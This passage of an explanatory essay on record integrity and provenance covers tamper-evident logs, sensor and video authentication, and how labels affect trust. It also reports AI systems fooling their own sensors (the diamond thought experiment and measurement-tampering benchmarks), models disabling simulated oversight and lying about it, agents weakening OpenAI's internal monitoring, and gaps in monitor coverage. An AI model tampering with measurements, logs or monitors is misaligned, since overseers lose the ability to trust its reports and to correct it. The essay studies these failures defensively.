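The operator now supplies h₁₂, h₃ and h₄. The investigator uses the first two to recompute R₃ and all three to recompute R₄. If both match, the first three entries have not changed, because the same h₁₂ and h₃ went into both roots. An operator who had lowered the amount in e₃ would need one value of h₃ to match the old root and another to match the new root.

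### Saved roots and outside witnesses

These proofs are reliable only if someone outside the company has kept the roots. If nobody outside ever saw R₃, the operator can rewrite all the entries, build a new tree and publish its root, and every proof from the new tree will pass. The operator can also maintain two trees, each internally consistent, and show one to the auditor and the other to the insurer.

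Outside witnesses guard against a log's operator rewriting entries or showing different readers different trees. A witness saves each root it receives, requires a consistency proof before accepting the next one, and may sign the roots it accepts. Readers who accept only roots signed by witnesses can be fairly confident that they all have the same tree, provided the witnesses are independent of the operator. If the operator edits an entry before any witness has received a root that covers it, the witnesses can't detect the change. An operator that sends out a root once an hour can therefore rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

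Certificate Transparency also lets a log's users check whether it has included the certificates it accepted. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed timestamp. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence that the log is not working correctly. Outsiders who monitor the log have to decide whether somebody issued a certificate wrongly, because the log does not assess this.

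### False entries and missing entries

If the agent's log also contained the entry "confirmed the account number with the supplier by telephone", although no call took place, the tree would protect this false entry along with the true ones, just as a sealed agent trace would. The entry may even become more convincing, since the investigator can verify that nobody has altered it.

Omissions are harder to find because a missing entry leaves nothing to check. If the agent made two payments and the runtime recorded only one, the tree with four entries would still pass every test. Numbering the entries helps a little. A jump from 17 to 19 shows that an entry went missing after the program numbered it, but an event the program never numbered leaves no gap.

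Evidence that the log is complete therefore has to come from outside the tree, for example from a second record kept by somebody else. The company's bank statement would list both payments, as would signed receipts from the bank if it issued them.

Another approach is to make unlogged actions fail. Major browsers reject certificates that arrive without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. A bank could likewise refuse any payment order from an agent if the order lacked an inclusion proof. This would guarantee logging only for payments through that bank, not for what the agent read beforehand or did on systems without the same requirement.

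### The diamond and the camera

An overseer who doubts the log can check the outcome instead, using a camera, a bank balance or test results. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to examine what happens when the supervised AI can affect that evidence too.

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and mechanical devices. It works in three steps:

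1. A trained model, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People rate the forecast videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast rates well.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge the video alone. Suppose one sequence stops a thief, and another lets the thief take the diamond but puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both predicted videos show the diamond in place, so they receive the same rating. Even if the system has no intent to deceive, a search for videos that look good will sometimes select the second sequence, particularly if it is easier to carry out.

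The false picture is a case of recapture, except that the system the camera was supposed to check produces the fake. It is true that the sensor produced the reading (p) and that the light had that pattern (q), but false that the diamond is safe (e).

Adding more cameras, perhaps watching one another, rules out plans that don't look good on all of them. But the system searches for plans that do, and if it can influence every camera, some of those plans may still leave the diamond unprotected. Matching pictures are then weak evidence that the diamond is safe, because the same plan produced them all. Sensor fusion in a car is more likely to work because an outside attacker usually has to reach each sensor separately.

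Christiano and colleagues favor using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. They argue that extra sensors might be enough in practice, but that nobody can be sure of that in advance for a much more capable system. They also consider it dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

### Asking the predictor

The predictor can correctly forecast that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has left only if it represents, in some form, the fact that a picture now covers the lens. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. The researchers wanted to train an additional part, called the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

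The simplest way to train a reporter is to use scenes in which people know the right answer, such as ones where a weak AI operates the building and tampers only in obvious ways. But two very different reporters would get every one of those scenes right. The direct translator turns what the predictor represents into an answer, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

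| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Somebody tampers obviously | No | "No" | "No" |
| Somebody tampers in a way no person could detect | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can include only the first two rows, because nobody could label the third correctly. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

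Christiano and colleagues then tried to improve the training data. A human operator could invent tricks that would fool another person and label the results, since the operator would know what had happened. But a reporter could still do well in training by simulating a more careful human observer, one who thinks of every trick a person might use. That reporter would fail on a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Using AI assistants to extend human understanding would cover more of these tricks, but it may not cover all of them, because the predictor could acquire knowledge more efficiently than any process that has to explain its findings to people.

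They reject a strategy as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails. This standard is very demanding, and it doesn't establish how often the simple strategy would fail in practice. At first sight, they thought it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator. In December 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear account of why the problem is hard.

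### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced four text datasets that make part of the thought experiment testable. Measurement tampering means that an AI system makes the measurements of an outcome look good without producing the outcome. Each example in the datasets has several measurements and a hidden true answer.

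| Task | Measurements | How a false success arises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault, written as short Python programs | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | The diamond is gone but the program still prints the right values | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyzes transactions | The AI in the story plans to mislead the auditor | The best method was far from perfect |
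| Rules for rewriting a text | Three features of the rewritten text | Other rules produce similar features | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Program correctness | Test cases | A wrong program passes all its tests | No method beat the simple baselines |

The last task is the most familiar. If someone asks for a function that adds two numbers and tests it on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, a function that doubles the first number will pass both tests.

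The detectors could learn from a trusted set of easy examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes did not. The untrusted set had no labels showing which measurements were false. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers.

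One of the researchers' most successful probes relied on failed tampering. If an AI deceives only one of two cameras, their measurements conflict, which would seldom happen in a failure without tampering. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was good, to find those that resembled the failed attempts. Extra sensors do not provide conclusive evidence, but they help here because they give tampering more chances to fail visibly.

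On the diamond task, this probe scored 93 on ROC AUC, where guessing scores 50. A second probe, which looked for examples unlike the trusted ones, scored 91. The researchers showed how to set an alarm threshold without knowing the true answers. They aimed to let through 5% of the false successes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

The paper contradicts itself about how well the methods work. In its results section, every method falls well short of a probe trained on the true answers, but in its summary table, four methods come close. The researchers considered the diamond task the least realistic of the four, and the methods did worst on the task most like ordinary programming work. That task and one other also lacked the telltale failed attempts that the best probe relied on.

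The larger limitation is that no AI was trying to get past the detectors. The researchers themselves wrote the tampering into the examples, and they used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters in the main experiments. They left open how the probes would perform against a system trained to avoid detection.

They also limited their hopes to concrete, short-term outcomes. With good detection, an overseer could tell whether an AI running a power plant was generating electricity or only buying and reselling it. Detection would not help much in judging the quality of an AI's research, because people do not know what to measure.

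### What feedback cannot guarantee

Later theory explains why the diamond problem has been so stubborn. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, write Y for a fact that the evaluator cannot observe directly. Let o stand for what the AI observes and v for what the evaluator observes. In simplified form, there are two ways to choose an answer:

honest answer = the most probable value of Y given o, by the AI's own model of the world

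simulated answer = the evaluator's best guess about Y given v

An honest answer can be wrong if the AI is mistaken. But the researchers prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Rewarding true answers might then seem enough.

Their two main theorems show how an evaluator's mistakes can keep training from producing an honest AI. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally gives the simulated answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an honest AI and one that gives the simulated answer both earn full marks, and training may produce either. No training method that depends only on feedback about behavior can guarantee the honest one.

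In one example, a weather station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. A capable AI that learns about the fault should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from other measurements. Developers can reward that behavior if they have readings from a second station. Without those readings, they may end up rewarding the AI for repeating the broken gauge's reading.

The result rules out a guarantee, but honest systems could still be common. It also does not cover methods that choose between AIs on grounds other than performance, such as by examining their internal calculations, an approach the researchers suggest. They assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than the original one.

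Five years after the thought experiment, the practical work is still at an early stage, and none of it has produced a reporter that an overseer could rely on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and telling it which level applies. Developers could then ask for the behavior that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, although no such evaluator exists. In October, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) described test models that deliberately withhold some of the vulnerabilities they find when scanning code. Researchers are still building such models, which they need to measure whether a method can recover the withheld findings.

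### The EU's logging duty

Legislators have so far concentrated on whether a record exists. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, for which logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

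The duty does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the start moved back a year to August 2, 2028, according to the FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

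Organizations that use a high-risk system will have to keep its logs for at least six months. Ben, a blogger at the software vendor Grepture, argues that companies should start recording now because nobody can reconstruct a log afterwards. Grepture has a commercial interest in this advice, but the argument is sound.

Article 12 does not require a Merkle tree, a signature or an outside witness. A plain file that the company can edit might satisfy it, although the Act's separate cybersecurity rules could require more. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, another vendor's page, lists ISO/IEC DIS 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging, among the unfinished standards that led to the delay. A standard can specify which events to record and in what format.

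### When the observed party can reach the record

Developers of the most capable agents already record far more than Article 12 requires. Their evidence includes the model's written reasoning, its actions and the logs of the computers it uses. OpenAI describes monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions, or trajectory, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. Other AI models review much of this material because there is too much for people to read.

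Some of this evidence has been very useful. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the evaluation group METR, notes that agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence behind and still seem relatively bad at concealing what they did. But unlike a bridge in a photograph, an agent can write files, run programs and change settings, possibly on the same computers that observe it, so it may affect the sensor, the log and the reader.

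AI models have already interfered with the systems used to oversee them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out ordinary tasks. The agents may have misread an instruction rather than tried to hide something, but either would affect the record in the same way.

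Coverage matters as much as tampering. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined the company's monitoring as it stood on July 21. They estimated that it covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). If a monitor covered 90% of activity and problems occurred at random, it would have a chance to catch nine in ten. That calculation fails if the observed party's actions help determine what goes unrecorded.

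Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and treating the systems that record and display it as critical to security. The agent's permissions should therefore not extend to the program that writes log entries or to the key that signs the log's root. If somebody gains that access anyway, outside witnesses can still expose later changes, but they cannot restore an event that the program never recorded.

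A transcript consists largely of text that the agent wrote or fetched, and a monitoring model has to read that text to judge it. The monitor is therefore in the same position as the agent that read the trade directory, and it must also keep its own instructions separate from the text it reads.

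## Challenges and independent witnesses

Log witnesses cannot verify that anyone really made the telephone call recorded in the agent's log. Checking whether a record matches the world requires evidence from outside the record. An investigator can change something in the world without warning and look for the change in the record, or compare the record with one from another observer, preferably one that would not have gone wrong for the same reason.

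### Switching off the signal

Someone who suspects that the face on a video call is a recording can ask the caller to wave. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) describes an automated version of this test that tracks the eyes. The system presents a random sequence of positions and brightness levels and measures how closely the eyes follow it. In a replayed recording, the eyes follow an older sequence, so the correlation with the new one falls to about zero. A deepfake generated live could follow the new sequence, but rendering adds delay, and the system applies a penalty that grows with the square of that extra delay.

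Shoukry and colleagues applied the idea to machines in 2015 with PyCRA, which stands for physical challenge-response authentication. It protects active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back:

1. The sensor switches off its emitter briefly, at moments that nobody outside can predict.
2. The receiver keeps listening. Without the emitted signal, it should pick up only background noise.
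3. If a stronger signal still arrives, it must have another source, and the system raises an alarm.

This tests statement q, that the quantity at the sensor had the reported value, whereas a signature supports only p. It needs no cooperation from whatever the sensor is measuring.

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), an extended account of PyCRA, reports three case studies. One tested whether PyCRA could detect attacks on a magnetic encoder, a sensor that measures rotation. Another tested whether the encoder could keep working under attack, and the third tested whether PyCRA could detect eavesdropping on radio identification (RFID) tags. The paper concludes that the method can detect and mitigate such attacks accurately and reliably. However, the sensor cannot measure anything while its emitter is off, so a moving machine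 may lose control if these silences are too long or too frequent.

### A race against the attacker

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, completely bypassed PyCRA on a medical drop counter, a sensor that counts falling drops of fluid. They object that a drop, unlike a bank card answering a card reader's challenge, holds no secret from which to compute the right reply. The sensor's signal also reaches an attacker as easily as it reaches the drop.

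The only secret in PyCRA is when the emitter switches off, and anyone who receives the signal learns this at once. The attack in *Sampling Race* works if the attacker reacts before the sensor can detect that the false signal has outlasted the real one. The attacker has some time to do so because a digital sensor reads its input only at intervals and its electronics need time to settle.

Suppose a sensor takes one reading per millisecond, and an attacker takes a tenth of a millisecond to go quiet after each silence begins. A reading would fall in that gap in about 10% of silences, so 20 silences would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of exposing the attacker. But if the sensor's electronics take longer than a tenth of a millisecond to settle, a reading in the gap can't show that an attacker is present, however many silences there are.

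Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust and general defense against spoofing active sensors existed at the time. An experiment on one device is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and random silences could still help protect a sensor that takes readings much faster than anyone can react. But the sensor may stay in use for years, and it would have to remain faster than attackers' equipment throughout that time. The eye test has a similar weakness because it can catch a live deepfake only as long as rendering causes a noticeable delay.

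### Lamps that mark a video

In a room, the verifier can put the challenge into the lighting without changing the camera. *Improvements to time bracketed authentication*, a 2003 paper, proposed lamps whose brightness, color or position would follow the sound in the room. People in a police interview could then see that the audio signal matched what they were saying.

Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, hide the variation instead. Their lamps flicker very slightly in a secret, random-looking pattern, called a code. For one point in a still scene, the brightness that a camera records at time t is

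y(t) = (l + c(t)) r + n(t).

Here l is the lamp's steady brightness, c(t) is the code, r describes how much of the lamp's light reaches the camera by way of that point, and n(t) is noise. An analyst who knows the code can recover r by multiplying each brightness value by the code's value at that moment and adding up the results:

r ≈ Σ c(t) y(t) / Σ c(t)².

The steady light and the noise roughly cancel out, because the code is positive about as much as it is negative.

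For example, a lamp has l = 100, a point has r = 0.5, and the code runs +2, −2, −2, +2. Without noise, the camera records 51, 49, 49, 51. Multiplying each reading by its code value and adding the results gives 102 − 98 − 98 + 102 = 8, and dividing by 16 gives 0.5, the correct value of r. If somebody later pastes in an object with a steady brightness of 50, the sum is zero, and the object comes out black, as if the lamp had never shone on it. In practice the analysis needs many more frames. Michael and colleagues used 450 for most experiments, or 15 seconds at 30 frames per second.

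Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a picture of the room as that lamp alone would light it. Added objects usually show up as dark shapes that cast no shadow from the lamp. Each stretch of the code matches one period of time, so the code also shows when footage was recorded. In a staged television interview, the researchers replaced a guest's answers with remarks from an earlier sound check. The code revealed that the guest had made those remarks before the interviewer asked the questions.

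Michael and colleagues demonstrated the method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a conference room and a public event where none of the more than 100 audience members noticed the flicker. They mainly measured how clearly the code comes through, so their results don't show how often an analyst would miss a fake.

The code is hard to recover from dark or overexposed surfaces, places the coded lamps do not reach, and areas with constant movement. Outdoors, sunlight overwhelmed the code across the picture as a whole, so the researchers had to recover it from the parts where its signal was strongest. Heavy compression damages the picture of the room before it damages the timing. An edit that changes only how much light a surface reflects, not shapes or timing, is especially hard to detect.

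The method requires control of the lamps but not of the cameras, so it protects recordings made by anyone in the audience. It suits a press conference but not a bridge collapse, where nobody would have installed coded lamps beforehand. It also cannot show that an event was not staged, since actors under coded lamps reflect the code too.

Somebody also has to keep the codes. If the venue publishes them, everyone can check a video, but fakers can also try to write the code into their own. If the venue keeps them secret, the public has to trust the venue's answer, and a politician's office might prefer to disown an embarrassing recording. Michael and colleagues leave open how the codes should be managed, but argue that a faker who had them would still need to make the fake look right under each lamp separately, which is harder than faking one ordinary picture.

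### Light that describes the speaker

Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)* that these codes do not depend on what happens in the scene, so a faker could copy them from a real video onto a false one. Michael and colleagues tested several attacks by people who know about the method and found that attempts to imitate the code tend to leave visible errors, though they do not claim to have covered every attack.

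Schwartz and colleagues built VeriLight, a system that makes the light depend on the speech. A small unit near the speaker films the face and reduces the speaker's identity and lip and facial movements to a 150-bit description. It adds an authentication code made with a secret key, then projects the result onto a nearby surface as light too subtle to notice. A verification service later reads the light from a published video and compares the description with the face on screen. Copying the light onto a video with different lip movements would produce a mismatch.

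The researchers tested VeriLight on 257 minutes of speech video and more than 1,300 pairs of real and deepfaked videos. It detected all the falsified videos, with a ROC AUC of at least 99, where guessing scores 50. The score was still at least 90 for videos with as little as 1.35 seconds altered. The design assumes a stationary camera within three meters of the speaker and at most 60 degrees to the side, which would exclude much of the audience in a large hall. It does not protect anything outside the face.

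VeriLight's unit is itself a trusted camera with a key. Schwartz and colleagues exclude tampering with it from their threat model, so a reader has to trust whoever set it up on the podium.

Other designs reduce the equipment or change the signal. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) can embed 128 bits in a ten-second clip by varying the spectrum of LED lamps while their light still looks white. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) needs no lamps. The speaker can wear a badge with two layers of fine lines, which form a moiré pattern that shifts as the camera moves. A fake has to reproduce the right relation between the pattern's shift and the camera's movement. The Protector, a pin that displays light patterns, is also meant to help people check recordings, but NodoZone's *The Protector* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee the rest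 of the video.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a picture desk uses two checks that each miss 10% of fakes. If the checks fail independently, 1% of fakes (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

Now suppose that some common cause defeats both checks at once for 5% of fakes, while each check still misses 10% in total. Let m be the total miss rate, c the rate of the common cause, and u the rate at which each check independently misses the remaining fakes. Then

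m = c + (1 − c)u,

so u = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The share of fakes that get past both checks is

c + (1 − c)u² = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053.

The desk would let through about 53 fakes in every 1,000 instead of ten. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Number of checks | Fakes missed if independent | Fakes missed with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
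| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

The rate stays at or above 5% no matter how many such checks the desk adds. The desk would do better to replace the second check with a much weaker one that fails for reasons unrelated to the first. If the new check misses 30% of fakes, the joint rate falls to 3%.

Extra checks also reject more honest records. If two independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of honest pictures, and a picture must pass both, together they will reject almost 10% of them.

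### Where common causes come from

Two signed photographs from two Pixel phones may not be independent evidence, because one person could use the same software flaw to forge both. Cameras from different makers would not share that flaw, but pointing them at the same television would still produce two misleading photographs. Depth checks help against this because they measure a different property of the scene instead of recording the same light again, as a second ordinary camera beside the first would.

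A false scene can also deceive different kinds of sensors. Some login systems check whether two devices are in the same place by comparing sounds and other readings from their surroundings. *Sensor-based Proximity Detection in the Face of Active Adversaries* (Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker can control several of these readings at once. Sensor fusion in a vehicle has the same weakness when one attacker controls the surroundings.

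Separate viewpoints make a false scene harder to arrange. A bridge shown on a television may look real when filmed from the front, but a camera at the side will show the television. *Video Liveness for Citizen Journalism* (2017) describes a system called FOCUS that recognizes when several users have uploaded videos of the same event, even from very different positions. Matching videos show only that the recordings agree, so an editor still has to find out whether the accounts that uploaded them belong to different people.

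Language models can make the same mistakes without an attacker causing them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

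Models agreed on more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even when their makers and architectures differed. Models from different makers can also have a hidden connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

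*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This measure probably overstates how many faults the models share. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both are scored against the same events. The 60% figure avoids this problem because it compares specific wrong answers, but it comes from models that are now old.

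### Second observers for agents

A company can challenge its agent much as PyCRA challenges a sensor. It might put an email containing a random six-digit number in the mailbox and ask the agent to find the number. An agent that invents its search results has one chance in a million of guessing it. A correct answer shows that the agent read the mailbox that time, though an agent that recognizes such tests might behave differently the rest of the time.

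Planted items can also test whether a log is complete, which a Merkle tree cannot do. Suppose the company secretly triggers 100 harmless events and finds all of them in the log. If the log were missing 3% of events at random, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the log is probably missing less than 3%. The estimate holds only if the planted events resemble the real ones, because somebody who removes only entries about stolen money would leave the harmless events in place.

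For the supplier's bank account, the company needs a second observation before it pays. The options differ in what they share with the agent's original visit to the trade directory:

| Second observation | What it could expose | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same agent again | A number the agent made up | The model, the runtime and the page |
| Have a different model read the saved page | A misreading by the first model | The page, and mistakes common to both models |
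| Fetch the page again over another network and account | A page that somebody altered on the way or showed only to this agent | The false entry in the directory |
| Call the supplier on a number already on file | The false entry | The company's own records |

Only the telephone call would have saved the $18,400. Agreement among the other three might have made the company more confident in the stranger's account number. Two agents that independently invented an eight-digit number would match about once in 100 million attempts, so matching numbers are good evidence that both agents drew on a common source, which could be the edited page.

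A second model is more useful for catching misreadings, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it will miss some. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. They recommend measuring the error for each pair of models on questions with known answers. A company could do the same with planted documents. Their tests covered multiple-choice questions and job applications, so the error rates for agents that browse and pay invoices could be quite different.

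Repeating an agent's work takes far longer than checking its receipt, so a company could reserve second observations for actions it cannot undo, such as payments to a new account.

The second observer also has to work without the first one's conclusions. If the first agent has written the stranger's account number into shared memory, and the second agent reads that memory before checking the supplier, it may simply find the same number there. The company can prevent this by giving the second agent only the supplier's name and a separate source, and comparing the two account numbers after both agents have finished.

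## How much a valid signature should count as evidence

A picture desk can't arrange a second observer for every photograph it receives. Often it has only the picture, a claim about what the picture shows, and a valid signature. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the amount by which the signature should change the desk's mind. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the mark = odds before × P(mark | genuine) / P(mark | fake).

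A mark here is any sign of a valid signature, such as a label on a website. P(mark | genuine) is the share of genuine images that carry one, and P(mark | fake) is the share of fakes that do. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second. If fakes carried marks as often as genuine images, the ratio would be 1 and a mark would be no evidence that an image is genuine, however strong the signature's cryptography.

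### One mark, two kinds of faker

The numbers in this example are invented. Before anyone looks for a mark, the odds are 4 to 1 that an image is genuine, and 60% of genuine images carry a valid mark. Most fakers are casual and either don't know how to get a mark or don't bother, so only 1% of fakes have one. A valid mark then raises the odds to

4 × 0.60 / 0.01 = 240 to 1.

Now suppose the image concerns a disputed election, and the people who might fake it have money and time. If they can get a valid mark half the time, it raises the odds only to

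4 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 4.8 to 1.

The table shows both cases for 1,000 images, 800 of them genuine.

| | Casual fakers | Determined fakers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine images with a mark | 480 | 480 |
| Fakes with a mark | 2 | 100 |
| Genuine images without a mark | 320 | 320 |
| Fakes without a mark | 198 | 100 |
| Chance that a marked image is genuine | 99.6% | 82.8% |
| Chance that an unmarked image is genuine | 61.8% | 76.2% |

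In the contested case, the mark raises the chance that the image is genuine from 80% to about 83%. The camera, signature and verification program may be identical in both cases, but the cases differ in who had a reason to fake the picture, which no validator can check. An editor who treated every mark as if only casual fakers were a concern would expect about one marked image in 240 to be fake, when in contested cases about one in six would be.

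If determined fakers made only 2% of all fakes and casual fakers made the rest, the odds that a marked image is genuine would fall from 240 to 1 to about 121 to 1, and half of the marked fakes would come from the determined fakers.

The result also depends on what counts as a fake. A real photograph of a different collapsed bridge, posted with a false caption, can carry a valid mark as easily as any other photograph. Suppose a quarter of misleading images were real photographs with false captions, 60% of which carried marks, and the other three quarters were casual fakes. About 16% of misleading images would then have a mark, and a mark would raise the odds only to about 15 to 1. The mark would still be good evidence that a picture came from a camera, but much weaker evidence that its caption was true.

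### What the labels tell viewers

YouTube labels some videos "Captured with a camera" in their expanded description. The Independent's *YouTube now tells you if videos were ‘captured with a camera’* quotes the accompanying text, "This content was captured using a camera or other recording device", which would also be true of a video made by filming a television screen.

YouTube gives the label a stronger meaning on its help page, saying that the creator used technology to verify the video's origin and confirm that nobody has altered its sound or pictures. YouTube also acknowledges there that somebody could point a signing camera at a screen showing synthetic content, which it calls "air-gapping", and says that such a recording would not be eligible for the label.

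But YouTube applies the label when it detects the right metadata, and a filmed screen can produce the same metadata as a real scene. So the rule works only if the camera's manufacturer catches the recapture first, and YouTube expects the quality of manufacturers' detection to vary in the near term. Viewers who read only the label won't learn about the rule or the doubt about enforcing it. According to the help page, a missing label does not mean that anyone altered the video.

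Google Photos uses similar words, "Media captured with a camera", but adds the name of the company that signed the information, as in "Info by Google LLC". This is closer to the logical form "K says p", because it attributes the statement to the signer. In Google Messages, people can press and hold a picture to see a section headed "How this was made". Sood points out that this section gives the file's history but doesn't show whether the content is real or fake.

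Apple makes a stronger claim in its advertising. Gregory quotes the company's promise that iPhone owners can now "prove the authenticity of an image". A buyer could easily take "authenticity" to cover the event shown as well as the pixels.

YouTube also tells viewers when valid credentials indicate that AI made an entire video. This label is probably stronger evidence than the camera label, because people who want to deceive viewers with AI video have no reason to add it. Someone might still add it to discredit a real recording.

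### How people respond to provenance labels

Viewers have good reason to want help judging images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants told real portraits from AI-generated ones with 54% accuracy, and they needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance. If they mistook real portraits for generated ones as often as the reverse, their judgment that a portrait was real would have a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or about 1.2, which is close to the mark's ratio in the contested case.

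*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of C2PA-style labels on social media. In it, 595 people in the US and UK viewed a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos, first without provenance information and then with it. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it.

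The labels helped when they disclosed an edit. They lowered trust in deceptive composites, made by combining several pictures, by 0.65 to 0.75 points, and agreement with the false claims about them by 0.82 to 0.92. But about half of the participants saw some labels that described the provenance as incomplete or invalid. An "invalid" label lowered trust in honest items by 1.14 points, more than the drop for the composites, and an "incomplete" label lowered it by 0.53. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the provenance with the credibility of the content. The same confusion could have hurt photographers who lost their credentials in Nikon's revocation.

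A less prominent result bears more directly on trusted-sensor laundering. For unedited lifestyle posts, agreement with the claims rose by 0.21 points after the labels appeared, but on average the ratings moved no closer to the truth, so agreement with false claims must also have risen enough to cancel the improvement on true ones. One of the study's items paired a real photograph of a meteor with the false claim that it had fallen into a volcano. An accurate history of such a photograph doesn't correct the claim, and it may make the whole post look more credible.

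The experiment did not include a fake with a clean camera credential, so it cannot show how many people such a fake would deceive. Participants also rated the same items twice, and some may have changed their minds only because they looked again.

A much larger experiment found that labels increase trust. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, published in 2026, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw six news article previews, three from a highly trusted outlet and three from a less trusted one. The pictures had no label, a Content Credentials logo, a label with details such as source and date, or a full label that also described verification and edits. The table shows how much each label raised ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no label.

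| Label | Credibility of the outlet's images | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full details | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The less trusted outlets, which included The Sun and HuffPost, gained slightly more from the labels than the trusted ones did. In the US, the logo alone did not raise trust.

Trattner and colleagues present these results as good news for publishers, but participants also seem to have read too much into the labels. To measure credibility, the researchers asked whether the outlet's images were fair, unbiased and accurate in economic and financial coverage. A signature is not evidence that an image is fair or unbiased. The researchers also made up some of the details in the labels, filling gaps in the public record and using the same placeholder text for every picture's edits. Participants had no way to check these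 details, yet longer labels still earned more trust.

The study excluded AI-generated images, so it shows that labels raise trust but not that they help people tell genuine images from fake ones. A label that raised trust in both equally would have produced the same results. The experiment also displayed the labels prominently, and a label inside a collapsed YouTube description would probably have less effect.

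### The dispute over imperfect marks

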